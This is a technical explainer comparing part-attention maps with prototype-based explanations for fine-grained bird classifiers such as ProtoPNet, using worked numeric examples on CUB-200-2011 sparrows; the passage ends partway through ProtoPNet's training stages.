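# Part attention, prototypes and training examples: what each explains about an image classifier's decision

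## Where a classifier looks and what it compares with

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as species of bird. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute an answer through many layers of numbers that mean little to a human reader. Researchers have therefore built classifiers that give an explanation along with the answer. Some produce a map, called part attention, that highlights the parts of the picture the network uses. Others add prototypes, which are stored vectors that the network compares with the parts of a new picture. These vectors are often copied from patches of training images, and the user sees the highlighted part beside the training patch.

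In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced ProtoPNet, a network that classifies a picture by comparing parts of it with prototypes. They illustrated it with a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, a small brown North American bird, and trained it on CUB-200-2011, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species that has become a standard dataset for testing explanations of this kind.

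For *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, Wah, Branson and colleagues collected the photographs from Flickr and paid online workers to mark 15 body parts in each. TensorFlow's catalogue lists the usual split as 5,994 training and 5,794 test images, which leaves about 30 training photographs per species. Identifying the species is hard because many sparrows look nearly the same even to expert birdwatchers. The 2011 baseline program was right for 10.3% of uncropped photographs, and for 17.3% when given the true positions of the parts, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. Single ProtoPNets later reached 76% to 80% on photographs cropped to the bird. The part marks are a large reason the dataset is still used. Of the five fine-grained benchmarks in *OPAL* (2026), a recent prototype method, only CUB-200-2011 has them, and they are needed to measure whether a prototype keeps matching the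 same body part.

### From a photograph to class scores

The network receives the sparrow as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each. In a convolutional network, each layer slides small filters over the previous layer's output, and each filter computes a weighted sum of the values beneath it at every position. Pooling layers in between shrink the grid, for example by keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two block. VGG-16, one of the networks on which Chen and colleagues built, ends with a 7 by 7 grid of vectors called the feature map. Each of these 49 vectors is a latent patch, which holds between 128 and 512 numbers in ProtoPNet and represents the image region at its location. Dividing 224 pixels into seven gives regions 32 pixels wide. If the sparrow's head is in the upper right of the photograph, a latent patch in the upper right of the feature map represents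 it.

That correspondence is a convention, because a latent patch depends on far more than its own 32-pixel square. Its receptive field consists of all the pixels that can affect it. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives a rule for finding the width of the field by working backwards from the last layer:

$$r_{l-1} = s_l \, r_l + (k_l - s_l)$$

Here $r_l$ is the width at layer $l$, $k_l$ is the width of the layer's filter, and $s_l$ is the number of positions the filter moves at each step. A three-wide filter that moves one position at a time adds 2 to the width, and a two-wide pooling step that moves two positions doubles it. VGG-16 has five blocks of three-wide filters, each block followed by pooling. The width grows from 1 for a single latent patch to 8 across the last block, then to 22, 50, 104 and finally 212 pixels across the earlier blocks. A latent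 patch in the middle of the feature map can therefore depend on almost the whole photograph. For ResNet-152, a much deeper network that Chen and colleagues also used, the same rule gives about 1,500 pixels, more than six times the width of the picture.

Some pixels in a receptive field influence the output more than others. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that pixels at the centre reach the output along many more paths than pixels at the edge, and that influence falls off from the centre roughly as a Gaussian. They derived this for simplified networks and found that the area of real influence grows during training. So the latent patch on the sparrow's head probably holds mostly information about the head, but the architecture does not guarantee it.

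The network turns the feature map into one score per class, and these scores are the logits. An ordinary convolutional classifier averages the 49 latent patches into a single vector and multiplies it by a weight vector for each of the 200 species. A part-prototype network computes its logits from similarities between latent patches and prototypes instead. In both cases the softmax function converts the logits $v_1, \dots, v_{200}$ into probabilities:

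$$p_k = \frac{e^{v_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{v_j}}$$

The predicted probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to all 200 logits changes nothing. If the logit for clay-coloured sparrow exceeds the logit for Brewer's sparrow, a close lookalike, by 2, then clay-coloured sparrow is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable. An explanation of why the network predicted one species is therefore also an explanation of why it did not predict the lookalike.

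Vision transformers, the other main family of image networks, build the feature map by cutting the picture into patches, turning each patch into a vector called a token, and updating the tokens through layers of self-attention. Each self-attention layer computes three vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the layer multiplies its query with the keys of all tokens, scales the results and applies a softmax to get weights that add up to one. The update is the weighted sum of all the values. For all tokens at once, the operation is $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^{T}/\sqrt{d_k})\,V$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key. From the first attention layer on, the token on the sparrow's head therefore takes in information from the tokens on the wing, the branch and the sky. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) points out that patches exchange information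 only through attention, since the other layers process each token alone. The final patch tokens are the latent patches of a vision transformer, and each has the whole image as its receptive field.

In trained networks, this mixing can extend even to nearly uniform background. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) describes background tokens that carry information about the class of the whole image, so a latent patch on empty sky could hold evidence for "sparrow". Leakage is information in a region's latent patches that comes from elsewhere in the image. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams argue in *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) that leakage undermines explanations by parts, because evidence attributed to the head may have come from the rest of the bird.

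### Two questions about one decision

Suppose the network gives the photograph its highest logit for clay-coloured sparrow, and a user wants to know why. The user might ask which regions of the photograph the network used. The answer is a map laid over the photograph, perhaps with the head and wing bars bright and the branch dark, and it involves no other photograph. Many vision transformers have a class token, an extra token that belongs to no patch and gathers information for the decision, and its attention weights can provide such a map. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026) shows how these weights, rearranged into the grid of patches, form an image of how much weight each patch receives.

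The user can also ask which earlier images the decision relates to. The answer is a set of cases, meaning training images or patches of them, such as the head of one clay-coloured sparrow and the wing of another. In the worked example of Chen and colleagues, the latent patch in the upper right of the photograph has a similarity score of 3.954 with a prototype for the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. The best match anywhere in the photograph for a Brewer's sparrow head scores 1.447. The network computes the logits as weighted sums of such scores.

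Knowing where a classifier looks does not establish what it compares that region with, or the reverse. Two networks can highlight the same bird's head even if only one of them stores any cases. A training photograph shown on its own does not reveal whether the match was to the bird's head or to the reeds behind it. Chen and colleagues made this distinction in the 2019 version of their paper, writing that attention-based models can only show which parts of the input they use and do not point to prototypical cases that those parts resemble.

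The word "relates" in the second question is imprecise, because every training photograph helped to set the network's weights, whether or not the network ever compares the sparrow with it. The weights also depend on more than the bird photographs. Chen and colleagues started with filters already trained on ImageNet, a much larger and more general image collection. Caltech, which hosts the bird dataset CUB-200-2011, warns that the two datasets share images. A photograph that never appears among the displayed cases may therefore still have shaped the network, and may even be the test photograph itself.

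### Reasoning from cases before 2019

Case-based reasoning is much older than ProtoPNet. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defines it as solving a new problem using known solutions to similar past problems. Its simplest form is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which in its basic version needs no training. It measures the distance from the new photograph to every training photograph, picks the closest few and takes a vote. If three of the five nearest neighbours are clay-coloured sparrows and two are Brewer's sparrows, the answer is clay-coloured sparrow, and those five photographs are all the cases behind the vote. Two photographs of the same species in different poses can be far apart when compared pixel by pixel, so later versions measure the distance between vectors that a network has computed. Searching the whole training set is also slow, and the nearest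 photographs may be poor representatives of their species, so prototype methods compare the new photograph with a small selected set instead.

The Bayesian Case Model (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2015) sorts data into clusters and describes each cluster by one real observation, its prototype, and the features that matter for that cluster. In the paper's illustration with drawn smiley faces, the prototype of one cluster is a green square face, and the features that matter are colour and shape, not the eyes and mouth. In an experiment, people did better at a task that required understanding the clusters when they saw this output than when they saw an earlier method's output. The output in effect provides answers to both of the sparrow questions, because it includes a case and the features that make the case relevant. The model can identify these features because they are already named in its data.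 A photograph has only pixels, so a network must first learn what could count as a head or a wing bar.

In *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) built prototypes into a neural network and first tested it on handwritten digits. The network compresses each digit into a vector of 40 numbers, computes the squared distance from this vector to each of 15 learned prototypes, and computes each logit as a weighted sum of these distances. One term in the training objective pulls every prototype towards at least one training image, and another pulls every training image towards at least one prototype. A second network, the decoder, turns vectors back into images so that users can see the prototypes. Test accuracy was 99.22%, compared with 99.23% for an ordinary convolutional network of similar size. Li and colleagues also distinguished their approach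 from methods that highlight the relevant parts of an input, a distinction drawn again in 2019.

Their design has two weaknesses when applied to the sparrow. Each prototype represents an entire image, so the bird, its pose and the branch must all match at once, even though the head may resemble one training photograph and the wing another. The user also sees pictures generated by the decoder, not training images. Chen and colleagues report that such a decoder fails to produce realistic pictures when it learns from natural photographs. ProtoPNet drops the decoder and replaces each prototype with a latent patch from a training image, so it can always show a real photograph.

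### What the explanation asks a user to believe

Actual photographs are persuasive, so an explanation that uses them should be judged on faithfulness as well as plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew this distinction for language models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, and it applies equally to images. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computed. Plausibility is how well it convinces people or matches their own reasons. Any birdwatcher would find two similar sparrow heads side by side plausible, even if the logit had come from the reeds rather than the heads.

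Li and colleagues described their network's explanations as loyal to what it computes. Chen and colleagues made a similar argument for ProtoPNet, because comparing the image with prototypes is part of how it classifies. Jacovi and Goldberg treat every such statement as a claim to be checked. Such checks are rare, at least in medicine. In *Deep Prototype Learning*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) examined 101 core papers on prototypes in medical imaging. They found that 26 offer explicit explanations by parts or cases, and four of those 26 test whether the explanations are faithful.

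There are several things to check, because a user who accepts that the bird is a clay-coloured sparrow since this head looks like that head has accepted three claims at once:

1. **The evidence lies in the region.** The similarity score on display must come from the pixels of the head. A wide receptive field or self-attention can bring in the wing or the background, and the box around the head would then mark the location of a vector and not the source of its content.
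2. **The region resembles the case.** The network finds that two vectors are close together. The user reads this as a likeness between two heads, in markings or shape, which is a further step, since vectors can be close for reasons that no birdwatcher would recognise.
3. **The resemblance produced the prediction.** The scores on display must account for the gap between the logit for clay-coloured sparrow and the logits of its rivals. With ten prototypes for each of 200 species, ProtoPNet starts from 2,000 similarity scores, and a user sees only a handful of them.

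## What part attention shows and what it leaves out

For an exact definition of part attention, take the feature map of one photograph and write $z_{ij}$ for the latent patch in row $i$ and column $j$. A part attention map gives each location a weight $a^k_{ij}$, where $k$ stands for the part, so a model with a head part and a wing part produces two maps for every photograph. Many models use the weights to build one vector for each part:

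$$v^k = \sum_{i,j} a^k_{ij}\, z_{ij}$$

The classifier then computes its logits from these part vectors. A location with a weight of zero adds nothing to the vector, except through information that has already spread from it into other latent patches. The sum covers only locations in the photograph the network is classifying, so no term refers to a training photograph.

Researchers can also compute a map after the network has produced its logits. The best-known example, the class activation map, usually covers the whole bird instead of separate parts, but its arithmetic is simple enough to show exactly what information a map over locations contains.

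### The class activation map

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, derived the map for networks that average the feature map and multiply the result by a weight vector for each class. Each position in a latent patch belongs to a channel, which is the output of one filter over the whole grid. Let $f_m(i,j)$ be the value of channel $m$ at location $(i,j)$, let $w_m^c$ be the weight of that channel for class $c$, and let $N$ be the number of locations. Leaving out a constant bias term, the logit is

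$$S_c = \sum_m w_m^c \, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} f_m(i,j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} \underbrace{\sum_m w_m^c f_m(i,j)}_{M_c(i,j)}$$

The network averages first and then applies the class weights. The second expression reorders the terms, applying the weights at each location before averaging, and gives the same number. The values $M_c(i,j)$ form the class activation map.

Suppose the sparrow photograph has a 2 by 2 feature map with two channels. The weights are (2, 1) for clay-coloured sparrow and (1, 1) for Brewer's sparrow.

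| Location | Latent patch | Map for clay-coloured sparrow | Map for Brewer's sparrow | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left (sky) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Upper right (head) | (6, 3) | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Lower left (wing) | (1, 5) | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Lower right (branch) | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | (2, 2) | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The averages in the last row are the logits. The head supplies 15 of the 24 units behind the logit for clay-coloured sparrow, and 6 of the 8 units that separate it from Brewer's sparrow. For a network of this type, the map divides the logit exactly among latent patches, but not among pixels, because each latent patch has a wide receptive field.

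Zhou and colleagues enlarged the map to the size of the photograph to display it. To locate an object, they kept the regions with values above 20% of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected one. Although their best network was trained with only class labels and no boxes, it had a localisation error of 43.0% on the ImageNet validation images when allowed five guesses. An older method, which traces the logit back to the pixels through the network's gradients, had an error of 50.55% on a similar network.

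Thresholding discards information. In the small example, the 20% rule sets the cut-off at 3 for clay-coloured sparrow and 1.8 for Brewer's sparrow. The head and wing pass for both species and the branch fails, so a user would see the same highlighted region for each, even though the network assigns one species 7.4 times the probability of the other.

### How part-level models choose their regions

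A part-level model must find the head before it can use the head as evidence. Part R-CNN, the earliest of the four models discussed here, learned to do this from human annotations (Zhang, Donahue and colleagues, 2014, *Part-based R-CNNs for Fine-grained Category Detection*). It has one detector each for the whole bird, the head and the body, trained on boxes from the dataset's annotations. A separate program proposes many rectangular windows, and each detector scores every window. During training, a window that overlapped an annotated box by at least 70% counted as a positive example, and one that overlapped by 30% or less counted as a negative. For a new photograph, the model picks the combination of windows with the highest product of scores, among those where the head and body extend no more than 10 pixels outside the bird's window. It then joins the features of the three windows into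 one vector and classifies it.

One version of Part R-CNN finds the 20 training birds that look most like the new one and places its windows partly by using the positions of their heads and bodies to estimate where the new bird's head and body are likely to be. The species of those 20 birds are not used in the class score. With features tuned to the bird photographs and no box supplied at test time, this version classified 73.89% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 72.73% for the version with only the 10-pixel rule.

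*Look Closer to See Better* (Fu, Zheng and Mei, 2017) introduced RA-CNN, which needs no part annotations. It has three networks that process the photograph at increasing magnification. A small proposal network turns the first network's feature map into three numbers: the coordinates of a square's centre and half its side length. RA-CNN crops this square, enlarges it and passes it to the second network, whose feature map yields a smaller square for the third in the same way. RA-CNN crops by multiplying the image by a mask with slightly soft edges, because training can adjust the square only if the output changes smoothly as the square moves.

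The proposal network learns where to place the square from a ranking loss:

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \max\{0,\; p^{(s)} - p^{(s+1)} + \text{margin}\}$$

Here $p^{(s)}$ is the probability of the correct species at magnification $s$. If the full photograph gives 0.60, the crop gives 0.55 and the margin is 0.05, the loss is 0.10. Training then shifts or resizes the square so that the closer view gives the correct species a higher probability. Fu and colleagues first place the squares where the last convolutional layer responds most strongly, so the network does not have to search from scratch.

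In MA-CNN, a part is a group of channels. Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Multi-Attention Convolutional Neural Network for Fine-Grained Image Recognition*, argued that a single channel might respond to something like a stripe but can rarely represent a whole part. For each channel, they recorded the coordinates of its peak in every training photograph, which for the 5,994 bird photographs makes a list of 11,988 numbers. Channels whose peaks fall near each other in one photograph after another go into the same group. The network then learns weights $d_m$ that approximate the grouping, and computes the attention map for a part as

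$$A = \mathrm{sigmoid}\Big(\sum_m d_m f_m\Big)$$

where the sigmoid function squeezes each value into the range from 0 to 1. One additional loss pulls each map into a compact spot, and another keeps the maps for different parts from overlapping. Every training photograph thus has a say in which channels belong together, but the finished network does not look up any of them.

PDiscoFormer comes closest to a prototype network. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2024), in *PDiscoFormer*, built it on DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from images without labels. PDiscoFormer stores one vector $p^k$ for each part and one for the background, and assigns latent patches to parts by distance. Leaving out the random noise that the method adds to the scores, the attention weight is

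$$a^k_{ij} = \frac{e^{-\|z_{ij}-p^k\|^2}}{\sum_l e^{-\|z_{ij}-p^l\|^2}}$$

If a latent patch has a squared distance of 1 from the head vector, 3 from the wing vector and 4 from the background vector, its weights for the three are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Earlier methods forced parts to be small and compact. Aniraj and colleagues trained without part annotations and only encouraged each map to consist of a few connected areas, so an open wing could be one large part. Removing this constraint from a model with 16 parts lowered accuracy on the bird photographs from 88.72% to 80.22%.

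The model then rescales each part vector, passes it through the same linear classifier, and averages the parts' scores to get the logits. If the scores from four parts are higher for clay-coloured sparrow than for Brewer's sparrow by 6, 1, 1 and 0, the logit for clay-coloured sparrow is higher by 2. A user can therefore learn how much each part contributed, which a highlighted region alone doesn't show.

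Aniraj and colleagues call PDiscoFormer's stored vectors prototypes, and the network does compare latent patches with them. However, all 200 species share the same vectors, which serve to distinguish parts such as heads and wings rather than species such as clay-coloured and Brewer's sparrows. The vectors are also learned in training without being copied from any training photograph, so PDiscoFormer has no source image to show for its comparisons.

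RA-CNN and MA-CNN are also more accurate than the early prototype networks. On uncropped photographs, Chen and colleagues list accuracies of 85.3% for RA-CNN and 86.5% for MA-CNN, compared with 80.8% for three ProtoPNets combined. So in 2019, the reason to prefer prototypes had to be the explanations they give.

### The 2019 claim, premise by premise

The claim of Chen and colleagues was that models built on attention reveal only where they look and "do not point us to prototypical cases". They did not set out the argument in steps, but their paper supports this reconstruction:

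1. An attention-based model explains a decision with weights over locations in the input image.
2. Those weights do not determine what the network detected at a location, or what it compared the location with.
3. A training patch is part of a faithful explanation only if the network used the patch, or a stored copy of it, to compute the logits.
4. Attention-based models use no such patches.

Part attention is, almost by definition, a set of weights over locations in the input image, so it cannot show which training images are behind a model's decision. PDiscoFormer's class scores for each part add a little more information, but they also refer only to regions of the photograph being classified.

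An attention map can show where the evidence for a class is in an image without showing why it supports that class. In the best-known example, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows a photograph of a dog with two attention maps, one marking the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other the evidence for a transverse flute. The two maps look essentially the same. A user who saw only the husky map would probably find it convincing, since it highlights the dog. Rudin, who also co-authored the ProtoPNet paper, therefore objects to showing maps only for the correct class, and points out that such maps could look just as good for a model that is always wrong.

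This is a single, chosen picture, and maps for different classes do not always coincide. Zhou and colleagues show a photograph of a domed building in which the map for "dome" highlights the round upper part and the map for "palace" highlights the flat lower part. Even when two maps look alike, some of the likeness may come from how they are displayed. In the 2 by 2 example, the unscaled values at the head are 15 for one sparrow and 9 for the other, and this difference disappears only after thresholding. A user who had the raw numbers for both classes could at least see which part of the image produced the difference between the class scores.

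The numbers would still not show the reason for the preference. Two classifiers could both produce the map 0, 15, 7, 2 for the sparrow, with the first responding to the colour of the plumage and the second to its pattern of stripes. If someone changed the head's colour but kept the stripes, the first classifier's score would fall and the second's would not. No one could predict this from the original map, because it has one number for each location, and the colour and stripes are at the same location.

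Suppose two classifiers both multiply every latent patch by the weight vector (2, 1). One learned the vector through ordinary training, while the other copied it from the latent patch for a particular training sparrow's head and uses the product as a measure of similarity. The two produce identical attention maps for every photograph. Yet only the second classifier's vector has a training patch as its direct source, and copying from a different sparrow would change that classifier's scores. A user couldn't tell from any number of attention maps which classifier is in use, and would have to know where the vector came from.

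Rudin and colleagues compare this to estate agents pricing a house. One agent says the price depends on the roof and the backyard. Another names comparable properties and compares their roofs and backyards with those of the house for sale. The second agent's explanation is more helpful if the price really came from those properties, but an agent could also settle on a price first and look for comparable houses afterwards.

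Chen and colleagues also object that attention models do not explain their own attention. RA-CNN's ranking loss explains why its squares tend to land on useful regions, but not why the square lands where it does on a given sparrow. The objection applies less well to PDiscoFormer, which treats a patch as part of the head because the patch is closer to the head vector than to any other. This explains the attention without referring to any training photograph.

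### Retrieving patches after training

A defender of attention models can reply that cases are easy to obtain without retraining. In the example, the first channel has the value 6 at the sparrow's head. We can run every training photograph through the network, find the few patches where this channel is most active, and show them to the user. If they are all heads of clay-coloured sparrows, the user has real photographs that look like the highlighted region.

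Chen and colleagues anticipate this reply and answer that such patches "do not participate in the actual model computation", so explanations built on them are not always faithful. This is true of the arithmetic of a single prediction, because nothing in the network corresponds to a retrieved patch, so removing or replacing the patch would not change the logit. Deleting the photograph file would not affect ProtoPNet's predictions either, but ProtoPNet keeps a copy of the latent patch as one of its prototypes, and deleting that copy can change the logits.

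Retrieval can also mislead because patches that score equally on one channel may differ on all the others. A training patch with the values (6, 9) activates the first channel as strongly as the sparrow's head at (6, 3), but it would add 21 units to the clay-coloured sparrow map, whereas the head adds 15. Ranking patches by distance over all the channels would reduce this problem, but the network itself would still not have compared the patches.

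Chen and colleagues are right to say only that these explanations are not *always* faithful. Retrieved patches may give a good idea of what a channel responds to, and a researcher can test that idea by editing photographs. But nothing in the computation supports the further claim that the network chose this species because of these photographs.

### Splitting a trained classifier into part prototypes

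Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks*, offer a more serious challenge, because their method produces part prototypes for a finished network and these do take part in the computation. It begins with the same networks as the class activation map, in which each class has one weight vector $v$. The aim is to write this vector as a sum of a few others, one for each part:

$$v = \tilde p_1 + \tilde p_2 + \dots + \tilde p_k$$

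The method first collects the latent patches of many training photographs of the class and stacks them into a matrix $F$. It then looks for two smaller non-negative matrices whose product approximates $F$. The $k$ rows of one matrix are the initial prototypes, and the other matrix records how much of each prototype every patch contains. Because prototypes can only be added together to approximate a patch, never subtracted, they tend to correspond to separate parts of the object. With three prototypes per class, Tan and colleagues obtained one each for the head, belly and wing of the birds.

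Next, the method multiplies each initial prototype by whatever number $\alpha_i$ brings the sum closest to $v$. A few prototypes cannot reproduce a vector of 512 numbers exactly, so a remainder is left over:

$$R = v - \sum_i \alpha_i p_i$$

In the final step, the method divides $R$ among the prototypes so that each share's heat map looks similar to that of the prototype receiving it. The prototypes then add up to exactly $v$, and all of the original network's logits and predictions stay the same.

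The clay-coloured sparrow's weight vector (2, 1) might split into a head prototype (1.8, 0.2) and a wing prototype (0.2, 0.8). At the sparrow's head, where the latent patch is (6, 3), they contribute 11.4 and 3.6, which add up to the 15 units in the class activation map. Averaged over all four locations, the head prototype contributes 4 to the logit and the wing prototype contributes 2. A user can also intervene on the prototypes. Tan and colleagues describe a photograph of an oboe that the network misclassified, apparently because one prototype responded to long thin pipes in general. When they set that prototype's contribution to zero, the network classified the photograph correctly.

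This partly answers the objection to retrieved patches, because the logit is the sum of the prototypes' contributions. However, different sets of parts can have the same sum. The vectors (1.5, 0) and (0.5, 1) also add up to (2, 1), but they would contribute 3 each instead of 4 and 2. Both splits reproduce every prediction exactly. The choice between them comes from the factorisation and the rule for sharing out the remainder, not from anything the original network does.

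The remainder is also large. Tan and colleagues tested the initial, scaled prototypes on ImageNet without it. A ResNet-34 with three prototypes per class classified 16.4% of the images correctly, compared with 75.1% after they added the remainder. With ten prototypes per class, it reached only 28.4% without the remainder. A vision transformer with three prototypes per class reached 50.8% without the remainder and 76.3% with it. Much of what separates one class from another is therefore missing from the parts that the factorisation found, particularly in the ResNet. After the remainder is added, the heat maps may still highlight the head, and by Tan and colleagues' measurements the finished prototypes match the same body part across photographs more consistently than ProtoPNet's do. This is evidence about where the prototypes respond, but the large gain in accuracy came from changing what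 they respond to.

The method addresses the complaint that attention over regions leaves out which patterns the network detects, but it also does not identify the training examples a prediction depends on. Each prototype starts as a pattern that many training photographs share, and the rest of it comes from the class weights. The finished vector is generally not the latent patch of any photograph, so it has no source image. Showing the user a training picture requires searching for photographs in which the prototype is highly active, which is again retrieval.

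### Attention over training examples

The word "attention" in the 2019 claim is broader than the argument requires. ProtoAttend, a method that Sercan Arik and Tomas Pfister introduced in 2019, directs attention at training examples instead of image regions. It uses the queries, keys and values of a self-attention layer, but the query comes from the new photograph, while each key and value comes from a photograph in a set of training examples. With $a_n$ for the resulting weights and $u_n$ for the values, the network classifies the vector

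$$v = \sum_n a_n\, u_n$$

This is the same sum as at the beginning of the section, except that $n$ runs over training photographs, whereas $i$ and $j$ ran over locations in one photograph. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.3 for two clay-coloured sparrows and 0.1 for a Brewer's sparrow, the network is using three training photographs, and removing one from the set would change the vector that it classifies. The method tends to put most of the weight on a few examples so that a person can look through them.

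ProtoAttend is therefore a counterexample to the claim that attention-based models can never point to cases. Chen and colleagues probably didn't have such models in mind, since the ones they list are class activation maps and networks that attend to parts of the image. In the sparrow example, ProtoAttend weighs whole photographs, so a user learns that the new bird resembles a certain training bird but not whether the head or the wing is responsible. Researchers also dispute whether attention weights of any kind reliably show what influenced a prediction.

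The claim withstands all three objections if "attention" means only attention over image regions. An attention map of this kind can show which latent patches supplied the evidence and, for networks that simply add up contributions, how much each patch supplied. It cannot identify the training photographs behind that evidence. In the example, the network learned the weights (2, 1) from thousands of training photographs, and a method called representer points can rewrite such weights as a sum over training examples. But that calculation needs the training data as well as the network, and a more detailed map cannot replace it. Without such a calculation, a training photograph placed next to an attention map illustrates the species but is not evidence about the decision.

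## How a prototypical part network classifies by comparison

ProtoPNet stores ten prototypes for each of the 200 bird species. After training, each prototype is an exact copy of a latent patch from a training photograph of that species. The network computes all its logits from the distances between these 2,000 prototypes and the latent patches of the new photograph.

### From distances to similarity scores

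The first part of ProtoPNet is an ordinary convolutional network, such as VGG-16, with two small layers added at the end. It turns the sparrow photograph into a 7 by 7 feature map. The last layer applies a sigmoid function, so every number in a latent patch lies between 0 and 1. A prototype $p$ has as many numbers as a latent patch $z$, and the network measures the squared distance between them:

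$$d^2 = \|z-p\|^2 = \|z\|^2 - 2\,z\cdot p + \|p\|^2$$

With 49 latent patches and 2,000 prototypes, the network computes 98,000 squared distances for one photograph. The published code uses the longer form on the right because a convolutional layer can compute all the products $z\cdot p$ at once. This confused a programmer on the PyTorch forum, who asked in *Similarity or distance?* why the code multiplies latent patches by prototypes if it is meant to measure distances.

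The class activation map also comes from products of this kind, but ProtoPNet's distance includes the two squared lengths as well, and they can change which patch scores higher. Suppose the prototype is (6, 3), ignoring the sigmoid's limits to keep the numbers simple. Its product with an identical latent patch is 45, and its product with the latent patch (6, 9) is 63, so a classifier that used only products would score the second patch higher. The squared distances are 0 and 36, so ProtoPNet scores the identical patch higher.

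The network then converts each squared distance into a similarity score:

$$s = \log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. Chen and colleagues do not give its value in the paper. If it is 0.0001, the highest possible score is 9.21. The score is then about 4.6 at a squared distance of 0.01, 0.7 at 1 and 0.1 at 10, so distant vectors add very little.

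Solving the formula for the distance shows how close the matches in the paper's examples were:

$$d^2 = \frac{1-\varepsilon e^{s}}{e^{s}-1}$$

The table uses an $\varepsilon$ of 0.0001. A smaller value would change the two sparrow distances by less than one percent. The last column assumes that a latent patch has 128 numbers and gives the typical (root-mean-square) difference between corresponding numbers.

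| Match | Similarity score | Squared distance | Typical difference per number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-bellied woodpecker, head | 6.499 | 0.0014 | 0.003 |
| Red-bellied woodpecker, wing | 4.392 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| Sparrow photograph, clay-coloured sparrow head | 3.954 | 0.019 | 0.012 |
| Sparrow photograph, Brewer's sparrow head | 1.447 | 0.31 | 0.049 |

The sparrow's closest latent patch to the clay-coloured head prototype is thus about 0.14 away, while its closest patch to the Brewer's head prototype is about 0.55 away. Even the weaker match is close, since each of the 128 numbers could differ by as much as 1. The network separates the two species by small differences in a latent space that users don't see.

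The scores for one prototype at all 49 locations form its similarity map. Suppose a photograph has only four locations, and their squared distances from the clay-coloured head prototype are 4 at the sky, 0.0195 at the head, 1 at the wing and 2 at the branch. The similarity scores are then 0.22, 3.95, 0.69 and 0.41. ProtoPNet keeps the maximum, 3.95, and discards the rest. The other locations can change this score only if one of them becomes a better match than the head. The class activation map, by contrast, comes from a network that averages over all locations, so every location affects the score.

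### From similarity scores to logits

Each of the 2,000 prototypes now has one score, $s_j$, and the logit for species $k$ is their weighted sum:

$$v_k = \sum_{j=1}^{2000} w_{kj}\, s_j$$

Training starts with a weight of 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between a prototype and every other species. It later pushes the negative weights towards zero. If the weights end at exactly 1 and 0, the two head prototypes alone give clay-coloured sparrow a score 3.954 − 1.447 = 2.507 higher than Brewer's sparrow, making clay-coloured sparrow about 12 times as probable. With the starting weights, the difference would be 3.76.

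Each species has nine more prototypes, and their scores can widen or reverse this lead. Weak matches also add up, because no score is negative. Ten prototypes at a squared distance of 1 contribute 6.9 in total, more than the single excellent match for the woodpecker's head.

The explanation presents this sum as a scoring sheet. *This looks like what?*, a survey of part-prototype networks by Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), lists what a user sees for each prototype: the training patch, a map of where the prototype matches the new photograph, the similarity score, and the weight that turns the score into points for the species. The match map also addresses Chen and colleagues' criticism that attention models do not explain why they attend to particular regions. ProtoPNet highlights the sparrow's head because the latent patch there is closer to the prototype than any other latent patch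 in the photograph.

### Three stages of training

In the first stage, training adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes together while the weights $w_{kj}$ stay at 1 and −0.5. It minimises a sum of three costs:

$$\text{CrsEnt} + \lambda_1\,\text{Clst} + \lambda_2\,\text{Sep}$$

The cross-entropy, CrsEnt, is high when the network gives the correct species a low probability, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the importance of the other two terms. For $n$ training photographs, with $P_{y_i}$ for the prototypes of the species in photograph $i$, these are the cluster cost and the separation cost:

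$$\text{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{p\,\in P_{y_i}}\; \min_{z}\; \|z-p\|^2 \qquad\qquad \text{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{p\,\notin P_{y_i}}\; \min_{z}\; \|z-p\|^2$$

Suppose the sparrow photograph were in the training set, with a squared distance of 0.0195 for its closest match to a clay-coloured prototype and 0.308 for its closest match to any other species' prototype. It would add 0.0195 to the first sum and −0.308 to the second. Training lowers the total by pulling the vectors in the first match together and pushing those in the second apart.

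The cluster cost counts only the best match in each photograph. One clay-coloured sparrow prototype close to one latent patch is enough to keep it low, and the photograph does not affect the other nine prototypes through this cost. The separation cost discourages prototypes that match something many species share. A prototype for branches would lie close to latent patches in photographs of other birds, as would one for a kind of head that clay-coloured and Brewer's sparrows have in common. ProtoPNet's prototypes should therefore tend towards whatever distinguishes a species from its lookalikes.

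The second stage is projection. At this point a prototype is still a learned vector that need not match anything in a photograph. For each prototype of species $k$, the network searches the set $Z_k$ of all latent patches from training photographs of that species and replaces the prototype with the nearest one:

$$p_j \leftarrow \arg\min_{z\,\in Z_k} \|z-p_j\|$$

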